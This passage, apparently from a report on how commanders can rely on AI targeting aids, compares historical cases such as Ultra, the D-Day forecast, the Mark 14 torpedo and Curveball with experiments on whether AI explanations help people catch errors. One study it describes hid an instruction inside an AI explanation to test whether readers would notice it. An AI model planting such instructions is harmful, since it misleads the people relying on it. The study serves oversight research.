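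Freyberg had a second source, an Australian radio unit on the island that was intercepting German reports, mostly unencrypted, of the fighting around Maleme. Lenihan thinks these must have revealed how weak the Germans were on the first night, but Freyberg's intelligence staff weren't trained well enough to assess them. Freyberg apparently learned from this, because he later chose his own intelligence officers and had them report to him daily.

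Lenihan doubts that Ultra made any difference on Crete, since earlier commanders had already placed troops to defend the same airfields. Acting on it more boldly could have backfired. Greek troops at Kastelli, a town to the west, defeated a parachute landing there on the first day. If Freyberg had moved them to reinforce Maleme, as critics say he should have, the Germans would have landed at Kastelli unopposed.

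### The D-Day forecast

Eisenhower, the supreme commander of the Allied invasion of Normandy, had tentatively set the invasion for 5 June 1944. Three teams of meteorologists worked on the forecast, one each from Britain's Met Office, the Royal Navy and the American air forces. ECMWF's *D-Day Analyses* describes how each team prepared its own forecast before they all tried to agree on one. Eisenhower didn't have to sort through their charts. According to Gene Pfeffer, a writer on military history, only Group Captain James Stagg, his chief meteorological adviser, and Colonel Donald Yates, an American weather officer, briefed him.

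The teams often disagreed. The lead American forecaster, Irving Krick, looked for past weather that resembled the present and expected the present weather to develop in the same way. The Met Office says his method worked well in continental climates but was much harder to apply to British weather, though it is not neutral, since Krick was a rival of its own forecasters. Early on 4 June Stagg sided with the British teams and advised against invading the next day. Eisenhower postponed the invasion, and the storm came as Stagg had predicted. On the evening of 4 June the forecasters predicted an improvement for 6 June, and they confirmed that forecast early the next morning. Stagg advised that conditions would be marginal but sufficient, and Eisenhower ordered the invasion to go ahead.

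Eisenhower couldn't have produced the forecast, but he could ask Stagg how confident he was and where the forecasting teams disagreed. He could also compare Stagg's forecasts with the weather that followed. When he confirmed the invasion, he had just seen one of Stagg's most important predictions come true. Popular histories say he also had Stagg make practice forecasts in the preceding weeks and compared them with what happened. If so, he knew how accurate Stagg had been, though only from a small sample.

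The three teams were not fully independent. Kevin Hymel, another writer on the invasion, says they all received the same information from reconnaissance aircraft and ships in the eastern Atlantic. If a ship had reported the wrong pressure, all three teams could have made the same mistake. Their agreement was therefore better evidence of sound reasoning than of accurate observations.

German commanders relied on forecasters too. According to Christopher Klein on History.com, the Luftwaffe's chief meteorologist reported that rough seas and gales were unlikely to weaken until mid-June, so the commanders thought an invasion impossible. They could presumably question their forecasters as easily as Eisenhower could question his, but questioning an expert doesn't help much if the expert lacks the data. The Germans had fewer observations than the Allies, whose extra data, the Met Office says, allowed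 them to track a ridge of high pressure over the Atlantic.

Eisenhower deferred to his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, on the D-Day weather, but he still made a decision. Stagg could forecast the wind, but Eisenhower had to weigh the danger of landing in marginal weather against the danger of waiting. He resembles a commander who accepts an AI system's label for a target and then judges for herself whether the strike is worth the harm. He also had more than the forecast itself, because he could ask Stagg why the weather would improve.

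### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo when the Pacific war began. Engineers designed its Mark 6 magnetic exploder to break a ship in two by setting off the warhead beneath the hull. The Navy started work on the exploder in 1922 under "extreme secrecy", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and first tested it in May 1926 by firing two torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* reports that one sank an old submarine and the other passed under it without exploding.

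Two shots could show almost nothing about how reliably the exploder worked. The chance of exactly one success in two shots is 18% whether an exploder works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

Secrecy and thrift then kept anyone from learning more. The Navy never printed the exploder's manual and kept the original in a safe, according to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020), an article on a website for engineers. A torpedo cost about $10,000, so crews practised with a water-filled head that let them recover it. They also set it to run deep so that it would pass harmlessly under the target ship. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out that these exercises tested neither the warhead nor the exploder and completely masked the problems to come. The US Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, although the Japanese navy did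 so extensively with its own, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

When the torpedoes failed in combat, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the submarine captains. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, got no satisfactory answer to reports that the torpedoes were running too deep, so he did his own tests in 1942. That August, the Navy officially acknowledged that the Mark 14 ran ten feet deeper than set. In April 1943, while the torpedo's magnetic exploder was still in official use, the submarine Tunny fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range and scored no hits. According to the naval weapons site NavWeaps, the Navy didn't order crews to disable the magnetic exploder until June 1943, and didn't fix the separate contact exploder until September.

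The Bureau's engineers understood the torpedo's mechanism far better than Lockwood did, but they were wrong about how the torpedo performed. Lockwood found the depth error by observing where torpedoes went. Engineers needed to understand the mechanism to repair it, but the captains could have known without that understanding not to trust the depth setting.

Combat results were also a poor guide. In 1942 American submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records examined after the war reduced the number to 109, according to the Defense Media Network. A modern force would similarly overrate its decision aid if it counted every destroyed building as a correct target nomination.

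Many captains eventually stopped trusting the magnetic exploder. NavWeaps reports that they left port with it switched on, as ordered, and deactivated it once out of sight of land. This may have saved some attacks, but the Navy then couldn't reliably tell from its records which exploder had worked. Similarly, an officer who ignores her AI aid's nominations near towns without reporting it would protect people there but leave the next headquarters unaware of the problem.

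### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'". The reports couldn't corroborate one another because they all came from one man.

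The CIA never had access to Curveball, an informant the Germans had interviewed, and the Germans refused to certify his information or hand over their interview transcripts. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, reports that the only American to have seen him was a DIA official, who met him once and had doubts about him. In early 2003 some CIA officers were in an uproar over his claims, but the State Department officials reviewing Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations didn't know this. Powell used the claims in the speech to make the American case against Iraq. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of the mobile production facilities Curveball had described, according to the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry.

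Some checks were possible even without meeting Curveball. The commission found that the DIA's human intelligence service had failed "even to attempt to validate" his reporting, in a passage reproduced by OnTheIssues. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* recounts that American contractors did replicate the laboratory he had described and found that "it works". It is unclear exactly what they replicated, but a working copy could show only that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one. An explanation of an AI output can mislead in the same way if it makes a label plausible without ruling out alternatives such as a bakery.

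The Germans who handled Curveball knew his weaknesses. In the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, German officials described his information as vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, and insisted they had made clear that they couldn't verify it. They had good reason to distance themselves from him by the time of the article, but they had earlier refused to certify the information, which supports their account. Powell received the conclusion without the doubts of the people closest to the evidence, much like a commander who sees only an AI system's label and score.

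### Staff work

Staff work may be the closest precedent for a decision aid. A commander's staff calculate fuel, compare routes and estimate enemy strength, and she approves a plan without repeating their analysis, since there would be little point in having a staff if she had to redo its work. But she can ask the officer who wrote the plan what he assumed and how the plan would change if those assumptions were wrong.

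A paper by Freyberg's own staff on Crete shows why such questions matter. On 7 May British intelligence estimated that the Germans "could" drop 12,000 parachutists in two sorties on the first day. It called its figures the maximum and noted that they did not account for anything the defenders might do. On 12 May Brigadier Stewart signed the staff's appreciation, a formal assessment of the situation, which was much more definite. It said that the first sortie at each airfield "will number about 500", gave the height from which the parachutists would jump, and stated that ships "will commence to arrive" on the third day.

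Many of these details were wrong. In the first sortie, 6,030 men landed around Maleme, Galatas and Suda Bay. Lenihan observes that the appreciation presented as fact some things that the earlier messages had only estimated or hadn't mentioned. Its readers also had orders to burn it, so they couldn't compare it with later reports. But Freyberg could have asked Stewart where the figure of 500 came from. If Stewart had no good answer, Freyberg would have known to treat the figure as a guess.

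A language model that condenses intelligence reports for a commander might also change "could" to "will". She might catch this by reading the original reports, if she can open them on her screen. The precedent of staff work supports approving analysis that she hasn't repeated, but much less so when nobody available to her can explain or defend it.

### What made reliance reasonable

The four cases differed in the safeguards available to the people who relied on the source.

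| | Ultra on Crete | D-Day forecast | Mark 14 | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested performance | Little record yet | Forecasts compared with the weather | Two live shots | None |
| Questioning | Authors out of reach | Stagg, in person | Complaints dismissed | Access refused |
| Independent corroboration | Local intercepts, poorly used | Three teams with shared data | Lockwood's own tests | None |
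| Someone who understood the source | Bletchley Park | Stagg and the three teams | The Bureau's engineers | German handlers |

In every case, somebody understood the source better than the person relying on it, so having an expert involved can't explain why some reliance was good and some was bad. Stagg was useful because he also briefed Eisenhower in person, answered questions and made predictions that anyone could soon check.

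Four famous cases can't show how often reliance on opaque sources succeeds. Curveball is famous because he was wrong, and commissions don't investigate the routine reports from unseen informants that turn out to be right. Outcomes also affect how people judge the reliance. If the storm had lasted through 6 June, Eisenhower's trust in Stagg might look reckless today, although he would have had the same reasons for it. Since these safeguards come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, they are at best plausible conditions that need testing on other cases.

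Testing carries over to decision aids most easily. A force can run software on thousands of old cases without destroying anything, which the Navy couldn't do with torpedoes. But the tests must resemble actual use. Testing a classifier only on clear daytime images would repeat the mistake of testing torpedoes with water-filled warheads, because it would leave the part most likely to fail untested.

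Corroboration also works for AI if the second source uses different evidence. Two classifiers trained on the same images and given the same footage resemble the three weather teams, which shared observations. Comparing the classifiers may reveal errors in either one's reasoning, but both will mistake a bakery for a munitions store if it looks like one from the air. An informant in the town would be a better check, even if he is less accurate on average than either classifier.

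Questioning carries over less well to AI aids. An aid with a language model can answer the commander's questions, but its answers come from the same system she can't inspect. She can get better answers from the people who tested the aid, if they recorded where it failed and someone can reach them in ten minutes. Secrecy can keep her from getting those answers, as it did with Ultra.

Unlike Stagg, who would have had to face Eisenhower the next morning, software has nothing to lose if it is wrong. The people who build and approve an aid do have reputations at stake, but that doesn't always help. Concern for its reputation should have made the Bureau of Ordnance test its torpedo properly before the war. Once the torpedo was in service, the same concern may have made the Bureau slower to admit the defects. A commander would be better off with an adviser whose reputation depends on spotting the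 aid's mistakes, such as an officer in her own headquarters who had no part in buying the aid and has spent months comparing its nominations with the results.

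## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Explanations can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching a machine's mistakes. Suppose a decision aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. An officer accepts or rejects each one without explanations, then does the same on similar cases with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
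|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Correct outcomes (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Error detection | 40% | 30% |

With explanations, her accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, an improvement a vendor could truthfully advertise. But she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. She accepts 90% of the right ones instead of 80%, and 70% of the wrong ones instead of 60%, so she now lets through 14 wrong recommendations instead of 12. The explanations have made her ten percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and that raises accuracy whenever the aid is right more often than wrong. If she approved everything without looking, her accuracy would be higher still, at 80%, but she would catch no errors.

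The explanations led to eight fewer missed targets and two more wrong strikes, so they did more harm than good if a wrong strike is more than four times as bad as a missed target.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, draws the same distinction. People who follow an accurate system may perform well, but they are merely complying with it. To test whether explanations help people catch errors, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report separately how people responded to it. Some experiments don't do this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When the advice is always correct, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if it contains no information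 about the patient.

### Experiments before 2025

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reexamined eight of the experiments that many researchers believed had shown the value of explanations. In each one, the AI would have done better with no human involved. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people helped by a model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. The explanations may have helped only by moving people closer to the model's answers.

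The pattern extends beyond experiments on explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Armed forces therefore can't assume that having a commander review the AI's output improves results. The finding doesn't justify removing the commander either, since her judgement is supposed to cover more than the accuracy of a label.

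Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,626 paid participants, choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either.

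The overall figures hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could spot most of those mistakes unaided, so participants may have learned to distrust the AI. When the AI got a logic question wrong, its explanation was a plausible argument written by one of the researchers, who wrote one for each wrong option because no software at the time could do it well.

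*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came close to testing whether a true and complete explanation works better than advocacy. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used a short formula. Everyone saw the same model prices, but only some participants also saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

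Near the end, participants saw an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it didn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom flat can use. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than participants who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. For a less extreme flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but estimates from those who saw the formula were still further from the true price.

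The participants had the whole mechanism and all the evidence, and the flaw was visible in the number of bathrooms, so a poor explanation can't account for this result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the detail overloaded people and kept them from noticing how unusual the flat was. Their fourth experiment supports this. When a note on the screen pointed out that the flat was unusual, without describing how the model worked, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

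*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap showing which parts of the scan had influenced the AI's prediction. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they could hide an improvement or a decline in how often the neurosurgeons caught the AI's errors.

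In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions influenced the doses, but adding simple explanations did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions. A military force that asks its officers whether they like an AI aid's explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations work.

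### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Early explanations were mostly highlighted words, heatmaps and lists of factors. Language models can now write a paragraph of reasons, like the one on the commander's screen, for nearly anything, so newer experiments are closer to her situation in at least that respect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student followed guidelines for effective praise. GPT-4, a language model, suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Adding GPT-4's written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to answer incorrectly when its suggestion was wrong, while highlighting the relevant words did not. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Each participant saw only four wrong suggestions in each condition, so the individual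 percentages are rough. The tutors' results still resemble the opening example. With written reasoning, their accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6%, but the share of errors they caught fell from 34% to 25%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. The 240 participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable for 16 cars, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct for 12 of them. Half the participants also read the model's explanation. Those who read it followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, significantly more than the 69.9% for those who saw no explanation. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who saw no explanation, but this difference was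 not significant.

Explanations may still have changed error detection, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four, so a large improvement is unlikely. Overall accuracy rose from roughly 62% to 65%, a gain of borderline significance, and both figures are well below the 75% that participants would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

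In the same experiment, some participants also saw two partial verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the written specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them did not change the rate. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement gave no clue to whether the advice was right, but participants apparently treated it as confirmation. The finding rests on only eight wrongly judged cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with disagreeing ones. Still, a screen that showed "footage: munitions store" and "radio calls: munitions store" could mislead a commander in the same way, especially if one model had produced both verdicts.

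In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people claims such as one that a windmill never repays the energy used to build it. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents of evidence that participants could click to open. They could either use the verdict or opt for more research. Some also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, and others read its reasons for being more or less certain. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

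Participants checked less when they got an explanation. A little over half of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who got no explanation. Warren and colleagues found no resulting increase in overreliance. But a commander who reads an explanation instead of looking at the drone footage is relying on the aid's account of evidence she could have seen herself.

The result most favorable to explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty students each answered ten logic questions from the law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers followed 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also read its explanations followed 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Greater willingness to agree with the AI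 can't explain both increases, because it would have led students to correct fewer wrong answers. The students who read explanations scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

The table shows error detection in the four experiments. Its rows are not comparable with one another, because participants had to reject the AI's answer and find the correct one on the logic questions, but only had to ask for more research on the fact-checks.

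| Task | Without written explanation | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging praise, tutors (Chen and colleagues) | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Judging praise, public (Chen and colleagues) | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Judging car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Checking claims, verdict explained (Warren and colleagues) | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Checking claims, uncertainty explained (Warren and colleagues) | 64.5% | 67.9% |
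| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The logic result is promising but fragile. Only 20 students saw each version, and the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 corrected answers out of 80 instead of 22. The paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake, and it directly compares versions only on accuracy. The result also conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations for the same kind of question made people worse at handling the AI's errors. One possible reason is that a person wrote that experiment's explanations of wrong answers and tried to make each option sound plausible, whereas a language model that has reasoned badly may include the faulty step in its explanation, where readers can spot it. If so, explanations could become less useful for catching errors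 as models get better at writing persuasive ones.

Cohen and colleagues also gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any version, while those who saw the probability an AI assigned to each option corrected 37.5%. These differences were not quite significant, and the two versions used different AI models. In a smaller study of the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but left their accuracy about the same (49.8% before, 48.8% after).

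### When an answer is easier to check than to work out

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations are useful when people can use them to verify an answer. Mishra and colleagues cite this argument as a reason explanations may help with logic questions but not with car prices.

Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. Checking this with pencil and paper might take several minutes. If the program adds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the reader can check the claim with one multiplication, which will give a different number if the program is wrong. If it adds instead that 8,633 resembles other numbers that turned out not to be prime, the reader learns something about the program but still has to do all the work of checking the answer.

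For an explanation to help someone catch errors in this way, checking it must take less effort than solving the problem afresh, and the check must give different results for right and wrong answers. A box drawn around the lorries in the drone footage meets only the first condition. The commander can confirm in two seconds that the lorries are there, but they would also be there if the site were a bakery. A pointer to the moment when a tarpaulin slips and reveals the cargo would meet both conditions, because she could skip most of an hour of footage and see whether the lorries carry shells or flour.

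The account fits most of the experiments reasonably well. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the text, step by step. An explanation of a car's price can mention the mileage and the scratches, but nothing in the listing confirms that the price is fair. Verbal descriptions of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the pattern is to solve. The experiment on praise seems to fit too, even though participants had the guidelines and could easily compare the reasons with a short piece of text, because checking the reasons saved them no time. They needed about seven seconds to judge the praise with no AI, and ten to twelve seconds when they also had written reasoning to read.

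This is an interpretation after the fact, since none of these experiments varied only how easy an answer was to verify. Cohen and colleagues caution that their logic and puzzle studies differed in AI model and explanation quality as well as in task.

People also need easy access to the evidence to verify an AI's claims. Warren and colleagues note that when earlier systems linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the documents appeared on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Every participant had the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how much they improved error detection. The results do suggest that a commander is much more likely to look at footage that opens beside the nomination than at footage that requires logging in to another system.

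Even an explanation that people can check may lead them to miss evidence against the AI's answer, because it usually points to evidence for it. A commander who goes straight to the slipped tarpaulin won't see the baker unlocking the front door an hour later. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer. Participants were less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes, but they also benefited less when it was right.

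*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, proposes largely giving up on explaining opaque systems to their users after the fact. Instead, qualified experts would test the systems' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. These tests would produce evidence about how an aid performs in general, whereas a pointer to the right piece of footage could help the commander decide about tonight's warehouse.

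### Committing to a view first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by requiring them to record their own first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with simple explanations. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Mishra and colleagues add that such designs require more effort.

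The third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offers some support. It asked people to price every New York flat before telling them that a model existed. Participants who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the surplus bathrooms. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

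Having people answer before they see an AI's suggestion doesn't ensure that they read its explanation. Spillner and colleagues had 283 participants predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, then see an AI's suggestion, then give a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. In the later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%.

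Spillner and colleagues found that people spent a little over half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending more time on disagreements is sensible when time is limited, but it doesn't help people catch mistakes they share with the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 buildings, and a commander who looks at the evidence first judges 12 of them correctly. The disagreement alerts her to those 12 errors, but on the other eight, the AI appears to confirm what she already believed.

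A reduction in overreliance needs the same scrutiny as a rise in accuracy. If forcing made the officer in the opening example ten points less willing to accept any recommendation, she would reject ten wrong ones instead of eight, but accept only 56 right ones instead of 64. Her error detection would rise to 50%, just as it fell in the original example, with no change in her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

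A nomination also makes it awkward for the commander to commit to a judgment of her own first, because she wouldn't be looking at the warehouse if the aid hadn't picked it out. Her intelligence officer could form the first view instead, by watching clips of several buildings, some nominated and some not, and writing down what each appears to be before seeing any labels. This would take more time than she has tonight, but a headquarters could do it routinely for nominations that can wait.

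### From paid volunteers to a headquarters

Most of these participants were students or people who take online studies for money. The car buyers took about 17 minutes and were paid £2.50. No lives depended on their answers, and most payment schemes treated all mistakes alike, whereas a commander has reason to fear striking a bakery more than missing a military target. It isn't obvious how this difference would affect her use of explanations. She might read the explanation more carefully because lives depend on it, or she might lean on it because it will look good in the log if an investigator asks why she approved the strike.

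The experiments also provide little evidence about expertise. The trained tutors judged praise no better than the public did when both worked unaided, so their results can't show how people with an advantage over the AI would behave. An officer who has spent a year in the region may see at once that an explanation is nonsense. Participants also worked alone, with no staff to question and no enemy trying to deceive the system. In the car study, they never learned which answers had been right, whereas a headquarters that records outcomes could learn over several months which of an aid's explanations tend to accompany its mistakes.

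The frequency of errors may matter most. The AI in the newer experiments was wrong between a fifth and half of the time, while the commander's aid is wrong once in 40 nominations in open country. Experimenters make errors common because, at the aid's rate, they would have to show people 1,600 recommendations to see how they handle 40 errors. But people watch less closely when automation is nearly always right, so even the low detection rates in these experiments may be higher than a commander's would be after 39 good nominations in a row.

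## Studies with soldiers, analysts and security decisions

No published study seems to have given serving officers a realistic command decision and measured whether explanations help them reject a decision aid's wrong advice. Experiments with military tasks have mostly used civilians. Those with soldiers or cadets either gave no explanations for the advice or mainly reported how willing participants were to accept it.

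### Operators of several unmanned vehicles

The most encouraging result comes from research on people who control several robots at once. Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues developed a model of what a software agent should show its operator, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It has three levels:

1. what the agent proposes and what it is trying to achieve
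2. its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is

On the brigade commander's screen, the ranking is first-level information, the lorries and radio calls are second-level, and the forecast that the stock will soon leave is third-level.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to play an operator directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response time did not increase.

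Researchers cite this experiment as showing that extra information helped operators both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Better performance alone wouldn't establish both improvements, because an operator who accepted every first choice would have been right in five of the eight missions.

If operators did catch more errors, it was probably partly because the agent's errors came from not accounting for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An operator who can see what the agent took into account can compare it with the report and notice what is missing. The commander could similarly catch a mistake about the warehouse if her staff had a note about a bakery and the screen showed that the aid hadn't used it. The screen would help her much less if the aid had misread the footage and nobody had another source.

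In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report that operators in their studies consistently performed better with more transparent agents, though the team is summarizing tests of its own model. Mercado and colleagues say that in earlier research the benefits of transparency came with more work and slower responses, which would matter to someone with ten minutes to decide.

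### DARPA's programme and its successors

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017, covering intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

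*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes a small DARPA-funded experiment in which 18 people watched a program play Amidar, an old Atari game. The program had learned by trial and error, and it seemed to use clever tactics such as hiding from enemies. But when the researchers removed a single enemy from the game, the program played significantly worse on average. One group saw only the game. The other also saw a graph of how well the program was judging its situation and how far that situation was from its training, a written interpretation, and a display of how the program would cope if the game changed slightly.

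People given explanations rated the interface 4.02 out of 5 on a user acceptance questionnaire, compared with 2.67 for the others. Their trust was also higher, at 3.32 against 2.60. The paper's abstract says this difference was statistically significant, but it was not (p = .058). They were only slightly better at predicting how the program would perform. They had received about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five.

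The acceptance questions covered, for example, whether the interface was useful and easy to use, so a high score means that people liked the interface. Participants had no wrong advice to catch. Since the program failed when the game changed, a good explanation should have lowered their trust in some situations.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) at Oregon State University made more progress by changing what people did with explanations. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, 124 participants predicted a program's decisions at 14 points in a strategy game, then described how it worked. Some saw which parts of the map the program attended to, some saw what rewards it expected from each option, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. Only those who saw both described the program significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Predictions were highly inconsistent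 in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

The team then adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help units learn from their recent actions. Participants, who knew strategy games well but had no background in AI, said what should happen next, watched what did happen, tried to explain it, and recorded what they had learned. They found significantly more of the program's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations without the procedure, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. They had therefore become better at telling good reasoning from bad, since greater suspicion alone would have produced more false alarms.

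This study is some of the better evidence that people can use explanations to find a machine's errors, but the participants were reviewing a recorded game. A headquarters could review last week's target nominations in the same way, but it would hardly have time to go through all the steps before a strike tonight.

Charles River Analytics, the company behind the Amidar experiment, later won a $1.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory for a project called RELAX, according to the company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*. In RELAX studies, the researchers gave people agents that did well in some situations and poorly in others, and tested whether explanations helped them understand when to rely on the agents, which is almost exactly what a commander would want to know. Jeff Druce, who leads the research, says the explanations did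 help. According to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), a defence magazine's write-up of a podcast, explanations significantly improved users' understanding of the agent, their choices about when to deploy it, and their trust in it.

The improvement in deployment is the important claim, but it is hard to assess because JED doesn't report who took part, how many there were or how large the effects were, and Druce is describing his own company's product. Higher overall trust is also an odd result to count as a success, because the agents were deliberately made bad at part of the job.

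### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, without reasons, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

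Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
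| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
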